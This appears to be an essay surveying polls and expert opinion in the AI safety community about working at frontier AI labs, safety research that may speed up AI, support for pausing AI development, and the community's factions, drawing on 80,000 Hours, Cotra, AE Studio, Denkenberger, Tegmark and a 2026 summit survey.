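| It depends | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 11 | Some jobs are worth taking, depending on the work, the person's seniority, or what the job does for safety or trust between labs |
| Broadly against | 3, 5, 9 | Capability is already ahead of alignment, so speeding it up does more harm than the side benefits can repair |

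Some of these answers are borderline. Expert 1 told people early in their careers that they should probably take a good technical job at a lab, which is nearly a yes. Expert 7's answer was nearly a no, because it advised scepticism by default, though it accepted some capability research with a big payoff.

The experts disagreed most about how much harm losing time would do. Expert 8 did not think that shortening timelines now would reduce safety much, compared with the benefit of having worried people in good positions when AI became dangerous. Expert 3 thought the lost years would outweigh everything else, because some safety problems take time to work through in sequence. Expert 9 argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capability work both slows capabilities and speeds up safety, and called people who speed up AI on behalf of "friendly" labs "extremely irresponsible".

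They also disagreed about whether worried employees influence their lab or come to adopt its views. Expert 8 believed that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing colleagues and company norms, rather than through the research itself. Expert 4 was less confident, and could easily imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there and coming to think the danger was exaggerated, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them beforehand. Expert 1 had noticed that people at capability labs tended to believe alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and social pressure.

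Experts 1 and 4 held nearly opposite views on seniority. Expert 1's warning about fundraising and publicity applied mostly to senior jobs. Expert 4 thought people who wanted to lobby for safety from inside should take only very senior jobs, presumably because junior staff have too little influence. The two views are compatible if the senior job comes with real power over safety, but few people can be sure of that before they accept.

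Expert 10 thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up AI, but still wanted employees to act as part of the company's "conscience". This expert recommended that employees spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, since managers listen more to good performers. They could use the rest to ask questions and object. The expert also advised them not to depend so heavily on the job that they could not leave. Expert 11, who cared most about trust between labs, thought that people who could not judge whether they were improving that trust should stay out of capability research.

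Several experts doubted that the label "capability work" was very useful. Expert 2 thought a full solution to AI safety would have to include methods that also make AI more capable, such as "amplification", in which people use AI to help supervise stronger AI. Expert 6 wanted to know how a project would affect timelines, takeoff speed and alignment research, and whether it would be published. This expert thought that, on balance, published work on the main obstacles to AGI was probably harmful, "but not obviously so".

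80,000 Hours thought the answers probably covered the range of views among the people it had asked, but the answers don't show how common each view was. Three of the 11 who replied were against, so the share among all 22 asked could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 11 were against, to 64%, if all of them were. Anonymity let people speak freely, but it also keeps readers from knowing which experts worked for a lab.

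A more recent poll also found opinion divided. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked EA Forum users in August 2025 to place themselves on an 11-point scale, from accepting capability jobs at a "less safe" lab to accepting only work or donations aimed at pausing AI. Of the 27 who voted, 18 to 20 thought at least some jobs at AI labs were acceptable, depending on how one reads votes placed between two points. About half of them accepted capability work, and the other half only safety work. Seven voters thought it wrong to invest in AI companies, four thought it wrong even to pay for AI, and two opposed using it at all.

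One voter noted that "OK to" refers to what is permissible, not what is best. Someone could think it was OK for a friend to take a job at Anthropic and still advise against it. The scale also separates "safer" labs from "less safe" ones without naming any, and that distinction may matter a great deal. Samin believes that dozens of people who do capability work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. He gives no source for the number, but if he is roughly right, a question about "the labs" as a group would not capture the main disagreement.

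### Safety work that may speed up AI

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, asked senior people about her plan to pay researchers to measure what AI systems built on language models could do in the real world. She expected the plan to bring powerful AI sooner, because better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help developers improve their designs. But she thought the benefits were greater, because the measurements could also persuade people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and support rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability.

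Cotra worried about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take a risky step, the most optimistic may take it even though most of the others think it is a mistake. So she wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years, and tried to include academics, lab staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. She asked whether, leaving aside other uses of the money, the programme would be "positive or negative".

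Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive about the plan or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions had been less enthusiastic, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a narrow majority of the 47.

However, Cotra chose the people herself, told them she wanted to launch the programme, and could see who had answered. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that someone with so much influence over the field's funding should have asked an independent party to run the survey. Respondents who hoped for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. Still, some well-known sceptics of the labs did not oppose the plan. Oliver Habryka leaned in favour, although he would have objected to a $5 million run that trained a frontier model to act in many game environments.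 Nate Soares had no idea whether it would help. He feared that such tests would give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do when they revealed something dangerous.

AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, found a similar tolerance in a larger group. In spring 2024 it advertised a survey on LessWrong and the EA Forum, promising $40 to charity for each eligible response, and about 125 alignment researchers took part. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally disagreed both that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" and that researchers should avoid alignment work with some chance of advancing capabilities. The write-up describes these answers as leaning fairly strongly one way but gives no percentages.

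The researchers also had to predict their colleagues' views. They wrongly expected the community to regard capability and alignment work as incompatible. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. Given these errors, the impressions that people in the field have of what "everyone" thinks about Anthropic also deserve little trust.

AE Studio's explanation was that researchers thought capability work was already moving so fast that alignment research could hardly speed it up. Researchers may also have seen the two kinds of work as overlapping, as several of 80,000 Hours' experts did. Two respondents complained that the questions were unclear. Neither Cotra nor AE Studio asked whether respondents approved of a company that trains frontier models, which is very different from accepting that a safety project might speed up AI slightly.

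### Support for slowing AI down

The same researchers who saw no conflict between alignment and capability work mostly wanted AI to slow down. More than 60% told AE Studio that they agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". AE Studio also described this share as roughly two-thirds.

The 125 researchers were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error on that figure would be about 8 percentage points either way, which would make it almost certain that a majority supported a slowdown. One LessWrong commenter gave up on the survey because it was long and badly worded, and suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved in the field.

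AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed the employers that respondents were willing to name, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, but not Google DeepMind or MIRI. This answers the charge that the respondents were mostly outsiders, but it does not show that their opinions were typical. The survey also did not specify who should impose a slowdown. AE Studio found that how much respondents valued personal liberty best predicted their answer, and suggested asking how they would feel about a government-enforced pause.

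Denkenberger offered EA Forum users more choices in August 2025, on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Converted from percentages, the 39 votes were:

| Position | Votes |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI at a safer American lab | 2 |
| Neutral | 2 |
| Regulate AI in some other way | 12 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 |
| Pause now in some form | 10 |
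| Never build AGI | 5 |

The median voter wanted a pause only if something triggered it. But the sample was only 39 people, and Denkenberger warned that it could be badly biased. The scale also put very different policies in a single order, for example ranking a pause in response to mass unemployment as stronger than a ban on AI agents. One user voted for moderate regulation, then noticed several conditional pauses further down the list that he would also have supported.

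Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, reported that he was the most favourable to speeding up AI of everyone who had voted in the poll by then. He had chosen no regulation and no subsidy, though only as a temporary policy. If this neutral vote was the most favourable, the other early voters had little enthusiasm for acceleration.

The FAR AI interviews seem to contradict this. Three of the 17 experts volunteered that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and only one supported it. One critic, Nora Belrose, had argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with weak models, make progress more sudden once it ended, and drive capability research underground. But *Big Picture AI Safety* covers what people saw as the community's mistakes, and that question tends to bring out critics of a campaign. Someone can also want AI to slow down but think that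 demanding a pause is bad tactics.

Many supporters of Anthropic also favour a slowdown, provided its rivals slow down too, so wanting a slowdown does not imply opposing the company. Someone who opposes a pause could also dislike Anthropic for other reasons, such as its lobbying.

### The camps within the community

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) divides the community into two camps. He describes one as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. The other camp thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction.

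By Tegmark's account, the first camp prefers voluntary commitments and the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. Leaders of the frontier labs and their critics both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 Tegmark offered the heads of all the American frontier labs a statement against superintelligence, and none signed it. He did not think a person's employer determined their view, because someone at a leading company had told him they would sign if they did not fear for their career.

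An EA Forum user who shared Tegmark's post wrote that they no longer really identified as an effective altruist because most effective altruists were in the racing camp. Denkenberger replied by citing the August poll, in which far more people wanted to pause AI than to speed it up. The user answered that the poll had missed the people who matter. No large donor had voted, nor had anyone representing Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism, and only one of the forum's 25 highest-rated users had. Both could be right, since the movement's ordinary members may want a pause while its funders and institutions prefer to work with the labs.

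In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them, in a report that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote and the organisers checked by hand. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the chance of AGI arriving by 2033 at 50%. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

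The organisers asked where the community should put more or less effort, but did not ask about the labs. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while respondents overall leaned very slightly towards less work on AI itself taking over. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and pressure on companies, and only 15% chose technical safety research. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it "much more".

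A commenter on the EA Forum objected to calling the survey's respondents the leaders of AI safety. He argued that the organisers had mostly invited people close to effective altruism and to two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this group accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers agreed that the event was skewed towards this group but said the answers still showed a wide range of views.

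Another commenter then named five other groups:

- people around MIRI, many of whom want to stop the development of superintelligence
- the PauseAI campaigners
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems, institutions and societies affect one another
- people around Anthropic, who are more positive about racing than the group at the summit, though the commenter did not think they shared a worked-out worldview

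This list explains more than Tegmark's two camps do, because it separates people who join Anthropic because they want it to win from people who fund safety research, talk to the labs and are uneasy about the race. But it is one person's sketch, and nobody has measured the groups' sizes or how much they overlap.

The same commenter suggested judging such a gathering by whether it invited each group's strongest critics of the majority view. He proposed, among others, Holly Elmore of PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Habryka for the MIRI group, Dan Hendrycks for the academics, and Ben Hoffman, who attacked OpenAI's founding in 2017. All of them have criticised the labs or their supporters, so a survey that leaves such people out is likely to make the community look friendlier to the labs than it is. The commenter guessed that the summit would get a middling score, and one attendee thought that about half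 of the five groups were decently represented.

The lab employees who signed the 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" also do not fit neatly into either of Tegmark's camps, because they build frontier models while asking for the means to slow their development. Nolan (2026) covered the statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
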